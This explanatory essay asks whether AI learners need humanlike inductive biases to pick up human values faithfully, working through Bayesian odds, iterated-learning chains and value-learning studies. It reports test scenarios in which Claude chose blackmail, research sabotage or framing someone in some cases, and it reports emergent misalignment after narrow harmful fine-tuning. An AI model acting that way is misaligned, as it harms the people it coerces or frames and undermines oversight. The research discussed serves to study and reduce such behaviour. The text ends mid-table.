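# Does faithful transmission of human values require a learner with humanlike inductive biases?

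## The question and the basic ideas

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems acquire their values largely from text people write, good behaviour they demonstrate, and their judgements about which of two answers is better. This material is finite, so a system has to extend it to situations it doesn't cover. Learners differ in how they do this, so researchers in cognitive science and machine learning ask whether a system that extends human examples differently from a human can still end up with human values, and what happens to those values when the system's output is used to train other systems.

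*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives a small, clear example of the difficulty. The researchers trained two copies of one language model, a program that learns to produce text by predicting it, on the same conversations about cheese, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. At least two rules fit these preferences: prefer what is cheap and accessible, or prefer what is American. Nothing in the conversations favoured either rule. Before this training, one copy had been trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by attachment to America. When tested on subjects far from cheese, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural politics.

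### Inductive bias and Bayes' rule

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another when the data fit both. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). He also proved that a learner with no such basis can do no better than memorise, so the word is not a criticism here. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which learners are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asked for another. One learner might offer "3,4 -> 5", with the number line in mind, and another might offer "3,4 -> 3", which stays closer to the characters in the example, and both answers would fit the data.

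Bayes' rule puts this into arithmetic:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis, meaning one candidate rule, and d is the data. The prior, P(h), is the probability the learner gives h before seeing the data, and the posterior, P(h | d), is the probability it gives h afterwards. The likelihood, P(d | h), is the probability of the data if h were true. P(d) is the average likelihood over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors, and dividing by it makes the posteriors sum to one.

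*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works through an example with two languages. Each has a single word, "Gavagai", which speakers use for some objects and not for others, and the languages agree about many of the objects. If a learner sees only objects on which the languages agree, the likelihoods under the two languages are equal, so the posterior equals the prior no matter how many objects the learner sees.

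The learner's confidence changes only when it observes an object on which the languages differ, and the size of the change depends on its prior and on how often speakers make mistakes. Suppose speakers err one time in twenty and the learner starts out 90% confident in one language. A single observation that fits the rival language cuts this confidence to about 32%. A learner who starts at 99% falls only to 84%, and a second such observation lowers its confidence to about 22%, so that it now favors the rival.

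For this reason, Griffiths and Kalish interpret the prior more as the amount of evidence a learner needs before it adopts a hypothesis than as a belief held in advance. They also warn against equating the prior with what is innate. A prior reflects everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to reach, including earlier data from other domains, limits on working memory and the biases of a general-purpose learning procedure. The learner doesn't have to represent probabilities internally. Bayes' rule describes what learning achieves without specifying the mechanism, so the same analysis can apply to people and neural networks.

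On this reading, a weak bias can strongly affect what a learner does when its training examples are ambiguous, even though a few contrary examples can greatly reduce that effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained language models to dispatch trading ships. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. On new cases where the motives conflicted, the charter group followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit group chose profit 92% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, charter-following fell to 13% in the first group and profit-seeking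 fell to 46% in the second.

### Values, and three standards for passing them on

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of values underlies several international surveys, distinguishes values from narrower things such as norms and attitudes. He writes in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023) that values "transcend specific actions and situations". Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends. People also use values as standards for judging actions and policies, and they rank their values, so a person's priorities show when two values conflict. For language models, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues use a simpler definition in *Value Drifts* (2025). They treat a model's value on a topic as the position behind its answers to questions that call for judgement. To measure it, they classify each answer as supporting, neutral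 or opposing, and average over many questions on the topic.

A value is a disposition to judge and choose that extends to new cases. This is theוcommon core of the definitions, and it is enough for the question of transmission. Schwartz adds that values come with feeling, but this working definition applies whether or not a language model feels anything.

A value defined this way is hard to infer from behaviour, even when one person is judging another. Schwartz considers a survey respondent who picks "protecting freedom of speech" as the most important goal for the country. The choice probably reflects tolerance and intellectual openness, but it could also come from an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears government control. The tolerant and intolerant respondents would answer differently if asked about their opponents' speech.

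"Faithful transmission" can accordingly mean agreement on the training cases, agreement on new cases, or agreement after many rounds of transmission.

Learners can fail to match their training data even on the cases they were trained on. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected survey questions on which the majorities of two social groups gave different answers, such as 200 questions that divide Americans by party. They trained models on mixtures in which one group's answers made up anything from none to all of the data. On questions that the training covered, the models gave the better-represented group's answers more often than its share of the data warranted. This held even on the training examples, and when the researchers compared full probability distributions over answers instead of the top answer alone. The effect was weaker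 on questions that the training did not cover.

The definition of a value requires agreement on new cases, and success on the training cases is poor evidence of that agreement. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues used a charter of seven rules but demonstrated only five of them in the final training. Models first trained on documents about the whole charter and models first trained on unrelated documents learned those five rules equally well. On the other two rules, the largest model complied 53% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents and 19% if it had trained on the unrelated ones. Testing only the demonstrated rules would have shown neither this difference nor that both versions fell well short of full compliance.

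A machine can agree with people on new cases without reaching its verdicts the way people do. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, hold that people and machines can work together effectively if the results of generalisation match, whatever the process. On this view, a learner could work in an unfamiliar way, provided that it favours the generalisations people would favour or that the data rule out the others.

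Agreement after many rounds is harder still, because losses accumulate. If each learner in a line had a 95% chance of keeping a value, and nobody restored it once it was lost, about 36% of such lines would still carry the value after twenty rounds. Errors in learning also tend to run in one direction. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, under certain assumptions, a long enough line of Bayesian learners ends up reflecting the learners' prior, whatever the first teacher taught.

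Researchers study such lines with transmission chains, experiments in which each participant's output becomes the next participant's input. The method is older than the theory. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments of this kind in his 1932 book, *Remembering*. He asked people to read a story or description and reproduce it from memory, then gave each reproduction to the next person. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) recount in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* that the material grew shorter, and that Bartlett's English participants dropped the supernatural elements of Native American folk tales or replaced them with familiar events.

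The linguist Simon Kirby brought the idea to computer models of language. In *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2001), simulated speakers learn from the utterances of earlier speakers, and linguistic structure evolves without natural selection or any reward for successful communication. Kirby calls this process iterated learning, in which each learner learns from behaviour produced by an earlier learner who learned the same way. Only a limited amount of data passes from one learner to the next, and researchers call this limit the bottleneck. Regular languages pass through it more easily because a learner can reconstruct them from fewer examples.

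Language models now also learn from each other in chains, since developers often train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Liu and colleagues found that students took on their teachers' leanings on opinion surveys even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions.

### How a language model gets its values

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the network predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. The result is called a base model. The text includes people's advice, arguments and moral judgments, so the network learns to continue those too.

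Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a smaller set of examples, preferences or rewards. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers supply questions with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. Next, people say which of two answers they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. Further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Some methods leave out the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. The documents about affordability and charters are used in an additional stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, which developers call midtraining.

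Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that reward training approximates:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The number β sets how much the reward counts. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the earlier model in place of the prior and the reward in place of the likelihood. An answer that is very improbable under the earlier model therefore needs a very high reward to become common.

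Comparisons can also contain no information about values. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning determined most of the values their models expressed, and that later training on standard sets of comparisons rarely changed them. In those sets, the preferred and rejected answers tended to express nearly the same values. As in the "Gavagai" problem, the competing hypotheses agree on the data, so the data can't be used to choose between them.

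Reward models have biases partly because developers build them from existing language models. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The researchers traced this kind of difference to the pretrained models.

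### Architectural bias and learned prior

Whether language models have humanlike biases depends on the kind of bias. An architectural bias is a preference that a network has before it sees any data, because of its design and training procedure. A learned prior is the set of preferences that a pretrained model brings to later learning, which it acquired mostly from its training data. A network whose architectural bias is unlike a brain's may still acquire a fairly humanlike learned prior from human text.

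The best-studied example comes from grammar. English speakers turn "The child is laughing" into "Is the child laughing?" A learner who sees only sentences like this could conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front, or that the auxiliary of the main clause does. The two rules give different results for "The child who can swim is laughing", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Can the child who swim is laughing?" Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky argue that children settle on the main-clause rule with little or no direct evidence for it. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) trained neural networks on data that fit both rules and found that networks which process sentences as plain sequences did not adopt the main-clause rule. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) extended the test to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and found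 that it too generalized by word order rather than sentence structure. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) tested models that had first been pretrained on ordinary text, and these favoured the main-clause rule, which depends on sentence structure. A search of one model's training text found pairs of statements and questions, but none that explicitly demonstrated the rule.

Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, separated the two sources more directly. They tuned the starting weights of 430 networks, covering four common designs, by training them on related tasks, and compared them with networks of the same designs trained from random weights. In one task the networks had to infer a concept from five examples. Starting from random weights, the designs ranged from about 64% to 73% accuracy even after 200 training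 steps, while from tuned weights they all reached between 82% and 86% after a single step. The earlier training had largely erased the differences between designs. Even with tuned weights, though, all the designs generalised poorly to problems far from those they had been trained on.

The evidence on morality points the same way, though it is less certain. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined how 14 models internally represent care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, five concerns that one influential theory places at the base of human morality. The models separated these concerns in ways that resembled human judgements. This structure emerged in pretraining, and later training altered parts of it. But a model can distinguish loyalty from fairness as people do and still rank them differently than any particular community does.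 Two networks can also learn different priorities from enormous amounts of human text, as the "Love" and "Freedom" reward models did.

Large language models also need far more data than people do. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues estimate that a human learner is exposed to 10 million to 100 million words, while a large language model is trained on trillions. They take this difference as evidence that the networks start without humanlike biases, but add that pretraining can give a network an entirely different set of biases from the one it started with. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) describes the biases of large networks as many soft constraints from various sources, and cautions that current language models need not share all the human ones. A learned prior can therefore be humanlike in grammar but not in some parts of ethics, and the results from Bencomo and colleagues' networks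 suggest that it is least reliably humanlike in cases far from anything in the training text.

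## What one learner infers from human data

A machine whose prior is unlike a human's can still learn human values if the data contain the right evidence. Bayes' rule shows when they do, once it is written as odds between two hypotheses:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of case 1 × likelihood ratio of case 2 × ...

Here, the likelihood ratio of a case is its probability under the rule people actually follow, divided by its probability under a rival hypothesis that the machine's inductive biases favor.

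If the two rules predict different behaviour in some cases, those cases favour the human rule on average. Enough of them will outweigh any prior that gives the human rule some probability. If the rules predict the same behaviour in every case, each likelihood ratio equals 1 and the odds never change, as in the "Gavagai" example. The human rule may also not be among the hypotheses the learner can consider. The learner then settles on whichever available rule predicts the data best, and more data of the same kind only makes it more confident.

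### Data that separate the hypotheses

Suppose a learner starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 against the human rule. Call a case informative if the two rules require different behaviour in it, and suppose people follow their own rule in 90% of informative cases and slip in the other 10%. Each time they follow it, the odds in its favour rise ninefold (0.9 ÷ 0.1), and each slip cuts them ninefold. Ten informative cases contain nine rises and one cut on average, which is a net gain of 0.8 factors of nine per case. The odds therefore become even after about

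ln(10,000) / (0.8 × ln 9) ≈ 5.2 informative cases.

Reaching 99% confidence requires odds of 99 to 1 in favour, and replacing 10,000 with 990,000 in the formula gives 7.9 cases. Such figures are averages, and chance matters with so few cases. A learner that sees eight informative cases, one of them a slip, ends with odds of about 53 to 1, or 98% confidence.

If only one training case in 1,000 is informative, the learner needs about 5,200 cases to reach even odds and 7,900 to reach 99%. That is very little data for a language model. The total depends much more on how rare the informative cases are than on how bad the prior is. Making the prior odds a hundred times worse adds only 2.6 informative cases, while making informative cases ten times rarer multiplies the total by ten. A learner that can ask questions, and asks only about cases where the rules disagree, needs eight answers to reach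 99% instead of 7,900 examples. Baines and colleagues' trading-ship models were similarly sensitive to a few contrary examples.

The calculation assumes that people's mistakes are random and fairly rare. If people broke their own rule in more than half of the informative cases, perhaps because they were tired or answered too quickly, the same calculation would make the learner confident in the rival rule.

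A neural network may also need more data than a fixed prior suggests. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that training can favour a simpler rule than the intended one even when the intended rule fits the data best. Their argument uses singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. In such models, a simple solution has an advantage because many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well. For a large number of examples n, the theory gives approximately:

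log odds of the simple rule over the intended rule ≈ (extra complexity of the intended rule) × log n − (extra loss of the simple rule) × n

Loss is the average penalty per example for predicting badly. Since n grows faster than log n, the learner eventually favors the intended rule, but it can favor the simple rule for a long time first. In the example above, the simple rule's extra loss is about 0.00176 per training case. If the intended rule needs the equivalent of ten more adjustable parameters, which adds 5 to its complexity, the learner favors it only after about 29,000 cases.

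Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect this to matter for values because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a shortcut could satisfy most of a long specification. The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian learner, but developers train networks by adjusting the weights step by step. As evidence that the two are similar, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work on small transformers that approached a simpler solution first and moved to a more complex one later. The simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one memorised the training tasks. A preference for simplicity can therefore help a network learn the intended rule as well as hinder it.

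They also consider the objection that developers have made models useful and fairly well behaved without any such theory. They reply that engineers also built early steam engines by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics once they pushed engines to extreme pressures. This analogy gives a reason to study the biases of networks, but it doesn't show that those biases have to be humanlike, since enough informative data would also select the intended rule.

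### Data that fit more than one value

Real data often contain very few informative cases. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) removed them to test which explanation language models would infer. It showed each model a series of choices by one user, who might always pick an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that pursues justice and writes informally. The user could care about avoiding harm or simply like formal writing. With the styles swapped, the model then had to predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding assistant that writes informally or a justice-seeking one that writes formally.

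Nine models released in 2024 and early 2025 followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and each did so less often than chance. The rate stayed at about 30% whether the models saw a handful of choices, 20 or 40, as the odds formula predicts for examples that fit both explanations equally. Telling the models to generalise the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step first lowered it to 25%.

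The result shows a strong preference for surface features, but not whether people share it. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked that people could recognise the values, and participants who knew which value a user put first predicted the matching choice 91% of the time. But they did not ask people to infer the value from the ambiguous choices alone. They also accept that predicting from the value isn't always reasonable, since someone who chooses formal writing forty times may well like formal writing.

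Good performance on the training data doesn't show which explanation of the data a model has learned. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, two reward models with different designs both learn to rank every training pair correctly.

Fine-tuning on ambiguous data can spread a value much further than the developer intended. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose. These answers fit both a narrow rule (favour free markets when discussing economics) and a broad one (answer as a right-wing person would). The model moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, while its answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely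 changed. Fine-tuning on left-leaning answers moved it to the left. When asked open questions about its views of various social groups, the original model never gave extreme answers, but the right-leaning economics model did so 28% of the time, and a model fine-tuned on the musical tastes of a conservative persona did so 51% of the time.

This result casts doubt on the idea that humanlike biases would solve the problem. Political opinions cluster among people, and a human reader guessing the economist's other views might well guess in the same direction. The model's learned prior may be quite accurate about which opinions go together, and this accuracy would lead it to the broad rule. Faithful transmission also requires the learner to know which of the source's traits to adopt.

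Fine-tuning seems to do more than bring out such associations. When Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in the original model's instructions, its answers shifted in the same direction but by much less. The comparison is not quite even, because fine-tuning used up to 200 examples. The shift from fine-tuning also persisted when they mixed in generic training data. That fits the odds formula, since ordinary conversations are about equally likely under the narrow and broad rules.

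Surface features of the data can account for some results of this kind. In research on "emergent misalignment", models fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, begin to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first suggested that a few good examples could reverse this effect almost at once, but the researchers later traced most of the rapid reversal to a difference in answer length. After they evened out the lengths, the models again went back and forth between good and bad behaviour as the training changed. Graham and colleagues likewise found that rewriting their answers in a chat assistant's tone, without changing the content, weakened the political shift.

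A model's state before fine-tuning also helps determine where the new behaviour appears. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on a set of questions before fine-tuning the models on narrow harmful data. From these recordings, they could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how well-aligned the answers were afterwards. But the same model went wrong on different questions after training on different data, so both its initial state and the data mattered.

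### Adding reasons and variety

A stated reason is consistent with far fewer motives than an action is. A model that refuses to blackmail someone might be avoiding punishment, might have recognised a test, or might hold that blackmail wrongs the victim. An explanation of the refusal can distinguish between these possibilities when the refusal alone doesn't.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. They put Claude in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime, and it took the unethical option 22% of the time. They then trained it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant always behaved well, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well,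 the rate fell to about 3%.

In a less direct set of examples, the assistant gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma but did not face one itself. Training on this set produced the same improvement as training on a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the model made unethical choices 19% of the time.

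More varied training data also helped, though less. Most of the earlier safety training consisted of plain conversations. When the researchers added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to these conversations, the model's behaviour in the tests improved somewhat faster, even though it never needed the tools. This makes sense if the original conversations were consistent with both "behave well" and "behave well in plain conversations".

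Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why these methods work, and the answers with reasons may have differed from the others in other ways too. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a less encouraging experiment. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose the ethical action, and another on the same number about AI systems that chose the unethical one. The documents also explained why the system had avoided the alternative. The researchers then trained both copies, and a third trained on neither set, in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

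On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on the ethical documents did best and the one trained on the unethical documents did worst. The two scored about the same in most conversation tests, and all three models were similar on average in tests where they carried out tasks. Including reasons in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will apply a value in cases far from that data. But the two experiments differ in several ways. Anthropic's most effective examples showed the assistant reasoning in conversation, while OpenAI used third-person accounts and left out safety training to isolate the accounts' effect.

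Written principles also leave gaps. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated more than 300,000 requests in which principles from developers' published guidelines conflicted. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI resolved the conflicts in distinctly different ways, and the researchers found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the guidelines. A principle such as "be honest and kind" rules out many hypotheses, but it doesn't settle which value comes first when they conflict, whereas examples of those conflicts would.

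### Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

In all these experiments, some further observation could have separated the hypotheses. That isn't always possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone act and tries to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how much the person wants it. People make mistakes, so the machine also needs some account of how they turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this a planner. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the person's behaviour in every situation, then

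p(R) = π

Even if a machine knew a person's policy π completely, which is the best data possible, every reward function would fit the person's behaviour. For any reward function R, there is a planner (a way of turning rewards into actions) that ignores R and produces π anyway. The person might want nothing and act from habit, want exactly what they do and plan perfectly, or hate everything they do and reliably choose the worst option. Further observation can't separate these accounts, and neither can questions, because the person's answers are also behaviour and each account can be made to predict them.

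Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help resolve such ambiguity. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the absurd accounts are among the simplest, since a short program can construct each one from the behaviour itself. A sensible account also has a counterpart that is about equally simple, in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans to fail.

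They argue that a realistic account of a person has to be longer because it must describe human error in detail. For example, experimenters have found that irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to include the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the results on simplicity also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language.

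People often infer what others want, however, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hold that people can't have learned them from observation alone. This is a strong argument that a machine needs some of what people bring to the task, but it doesn't show that it needs humanlike biases in general. Developers could build the assumptions in, or a model could draw on text in which people describe choices as mistakes or regrets. To use that text, the model would have to assume that people mostly mean what they write, which is much simpler than a full theory of human error.

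Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a machine could learn about the way someone plans. They simulated characters moving around a grid with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some characters planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by nearby rewards, and some also acted partly at random. A neural network had to infer what each character wanted. The researchers scored its answer by the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by acting on it.

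A network that assumed perfect planning earned 67% on average, and one that assumed good planning with random noise earned 80%. A network that learned how the characters planned earned about 90% when it was first trained on tasks where the characters' rewards were given, and 86% when it started from perfect planning and adjusted from there. Without either kind of help, it earned less than 3%.

That last network still predicted behaviour best. When the walls moved, it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's actions, against 64% for the version that started from perfect planning. It had learned a planner and a reward function that together reproduced the behaviour, but the reward function was almost useless on its own. A developer who compared the networks by their predictions would have chosen the one that had learned least about what the characters wanted.

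The experiment also shows a disadvantage of learning the planner. When the characters planned perfectly, the learned planners recovered about 87% of the reward, compared with 98% for an exact mathematical planner. The exact planner recovered only 9% when the characters acted with random noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that machines will need a mixture of learning and built-in knowledge of human biases, at least until learned planners improve. They tested only simulated characters, whose errors were much simpler than those of real people.

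### Values outside the learner's hypotheses

A learner may also be unable to represent what people value. Suppose people tell a painful truth when the listener can act on it and are kind otherwise, so they choose honesty in 14 of 20 cases and kindness in six. The learner can consider only two rules, "always be honest" and "always be kind", and assumes people break whichever rule they follow 10% of the time. If it starts with even odds, it ends with odds of 9⁸, or about 43 million to 1, in favour of "always be honest". Another 20 cases in the same proportions would square those odds.

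The learner treats the six kind answers as slips, although they are part of the human rule. It could notice that something is wrong, since it expected two slips and would see six or more only about 1% of the time. But it would have to check how well its best hypothesis fits the data, because Bayes' rule on its own only compares hypotheses with each other.

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that machines can infer the wrong preferences when they ignore how people understand a situation. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but she can reach the bakery only through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

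A standard learner calculates P(R | behaviour), the probability of each reward function R given what Alice does, and assumes that she plans with an accurate map of the world. Rane and colleagues add her own simplified map, M, as a second unknown:

P(R, M | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, M) × P(R, M)

They also give a limit on how much performance a learner can lose by ignoring M:

loss ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

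R_max is the largest possible reward, and D measures the greatest difference between the true map and the person's. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the factor γ / (1 − γ)² from 90 to 9,900, so when the learner plans far ahead, mistakes about what people know can reduce its reward much more. The formula gives the most the learner could lose, and the actual loss may be far smaller.

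To test the idea, Rane and colleagues simulated people in three mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow one. The walls had openings that only some of the simulated people noticed. In the hardest case, a person preferred pink but missed the openings, so they saw a route to pink in only one maze and went to yellow in the other two. The standard learner concluded with high confidence that this person preferred yellow. The learner that also considered the person's mental map of the maze correctly inferred that they preferred pink.

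The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% identified the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Across the four cases, their judgements correlated at 0.97 with those of the learner that considered the map and at 0.76 with those of the standard one, though four cases are too few to say much about the size of the difference. The researchers also told participants that some people might not notice the openings, so the experiment shows that people can use this hypothesis when given it, but not that they would have thought of it themselves. The successful learner also had the hypothesis built in.

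Seeing more routes of the same kind would not have helped the standard learner, and it could not have asked whether Alice knew about the unlocked building, because none of its hypotheses allowed for her not knowing. Large language models are less restricted, since their training data describes ignorance, forgetfulness and many kinds of mistakes. They may give an unfamiliar human value a very low probability, which is a much smaller problem than giving it zero. No amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero, but with the same 10% rate of slips as before, a learner that starts at a billion to 1 against the human rule needs only about 12 informative cases to reach even odds.

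## Why repeated learning moves toward the learners' prior

A single learner can reach the human rule from a bad prior if it sees enough informative cases. But in a line of learners, only the first sees what the original people did, and each later learner applies its prior to the behaviour of the one before it. Griffiths and Kalish proved their theorem about such lines with languages in mind, but they expected it to hold for anything transmitted this way, including legends, religious concepts and social norms.

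### The chain and the proof

A learner in the line sees data d, chooses a hypothesis h and acts on it, and its actions become the data for the next learner. Since the next learner has no other access to the past, its chance of adopting a hypothesis depends only on which hypothesis its teacher held. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a Markov chain. The chance of moving from hypothesis j to hypothesis i in one step is

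P(learner holds i | teacher holds j) = Σ_d P(i | d) × P(d | j)

The sum runs over every set of data the teacher might produce. P(d | j) is the chance that a teacher who holds j produces d, and P(i | d) is the chance that a learner who sees d chooses i. Griffiths and Kalish begin with sampling learners, which choose each hypothesis with its posterior probability, so Bayes' rule gives P(i | d).

A stationary distribution is a set of long-run probabilities that further steps leave unchanged. To see that the prior is one, suppose the teacher holds each hypothesis j with its prior probability, P(j). The learner then holds i with probability

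Σ_d P(i | d) × [Σ_j P(d | j) × P(j)]

The expression in square brackets is the average likelihood of the data, which is P(d) in Bayes' rule. By the same rule, P(i | d) equals P(d | i) × P(i) / P(d). The two P(d) terms cancel, which leaves

P(i) × Σ_d P(d | i) = P(i)

because the probabilities of all the data that a holder of i might produce add up to one. So the learner holds i with its prior probability, just as the teacher did.

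A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there. A chain that starts elsewhere also approaches this stationary distribution, by a standard theorem about Markov chains, if every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't cycle through them in a fixed rhythm. Griffiths and Kalish give the intuition that the original data enter the chain only once, while the prior affects every step. In the long run, learners behave as if each had drawn a hypothesis from the prior and followed it, without having seen anyone else's behaviour. Statisticians use the same alternation between data and hypotheses, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from distributions too complex to compute directly.

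The proof places no condition on how good the original data were or how much of them each learner saw. It assumes that all learners share one prior, that each learns from a single teacher, that they know how often teachers make errors, and that they sample hypotheses from their posterior. In a recent survey, *Iterated Learning*, Smith (2025) writes that outcomes generally reflect the learners' priors but match them exactly only in some restricted cases. He calls the effect of mixing learners with different biases an open question.

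### An example with two norms

Suppose a community can divide food by one of two norms. Norm A requires equal shares, and norm B requires shares according to need. Learners give A a prior of 0.8 and B a prior of 0.2. Each learner sees its teacher divide food once, in a case where the norms require different divisions. Teachers make a mistake one time in ten.

If the case fits A, the learner's posterior for A rises to 0.72 / 0.74, or about 0.97. If the case fits B, the posterior for A falls to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. A teacher who holds B produces a case that fits B 90% of the time and one that fits A 10% of the time, so the learner's chance of switching to A is

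0.9 × 0.308 + 0.1 × 0.973 = 0.374

If the teacher holds A, the same calculation gives a 0.094 chance that the learner adopts B. A learner is four times as likely to adopt the other norm when the teacher holds B as when the teacher holds A, even though teachers of both norms are equally reliable.

In the long run, switches from A to B must be as frequent as switches from B to A. When 80% of learners hold A and 20% hold B, 0.8 × 0.094 = 0.075 of all steps go from A to B, and 0.2 × 0.374 = 0.075 go from B to A. The chain therefore settles at 80% A, which matches the prior, consistent with the theorem.

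A chain keeps switching between values even after it reaches its stationary distribution. In this example, it stays at A for about 11 learners on average, then at B for two or three. Griffiths and Kalish also analysed a very large population in which each learner copies one randomly chosen member. The proportions in that population converge to about 80% holding A and 20% holding B. Repeated learning of this kind doesn't produce agreement unless the prior is concentrated on one value.

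In the example, if everyone in the original community held B, human or machine learners with this prior would eventually lose it in four cases out of five. A humanlike prior leads to an end point that human learners would also have reached by the same process. That end point matches the values people hold now only if human culture has already settled at the human prior. A value that people maintain against their own inclinations, through schooling or law, for example, could disappear even if every learner were perfectly humanlike.

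### How quickly a value is lost

For practical purposes, the speed of the change can matter more than the end point. Griffiths and Kalish measure it with the second eigenvalue of the table of switching probabilities, a number that controls how much influence the starting point keeps at each step. With two norms it is

1 − 0.374 − 0.094 = 0.532

At every step, the distance between the chain's current probabilities and the prior shrinks to 53.2% of what it was. For a chain that starts at B, the chance that the nth learner holds B is therefore

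0.2 + 0.8 × 0.532ⁿ

This gives 0.63 after one learner, 0.43 after two and 0.23 after five. The original community's norm has almost no influence by then.

More data at each step slows the loss without changing the end point. Extending the same calculation to learners who see several informative cases from their teacher gives these figures:

| Informative cases per learner | Chance of switching from B to A | Second eigenvalue | Chance that B survives at the fifth learner | Learners needed to halve the distance to the prior |
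|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.374 | 0.532 | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.867 | 0.59 | 4.9 |
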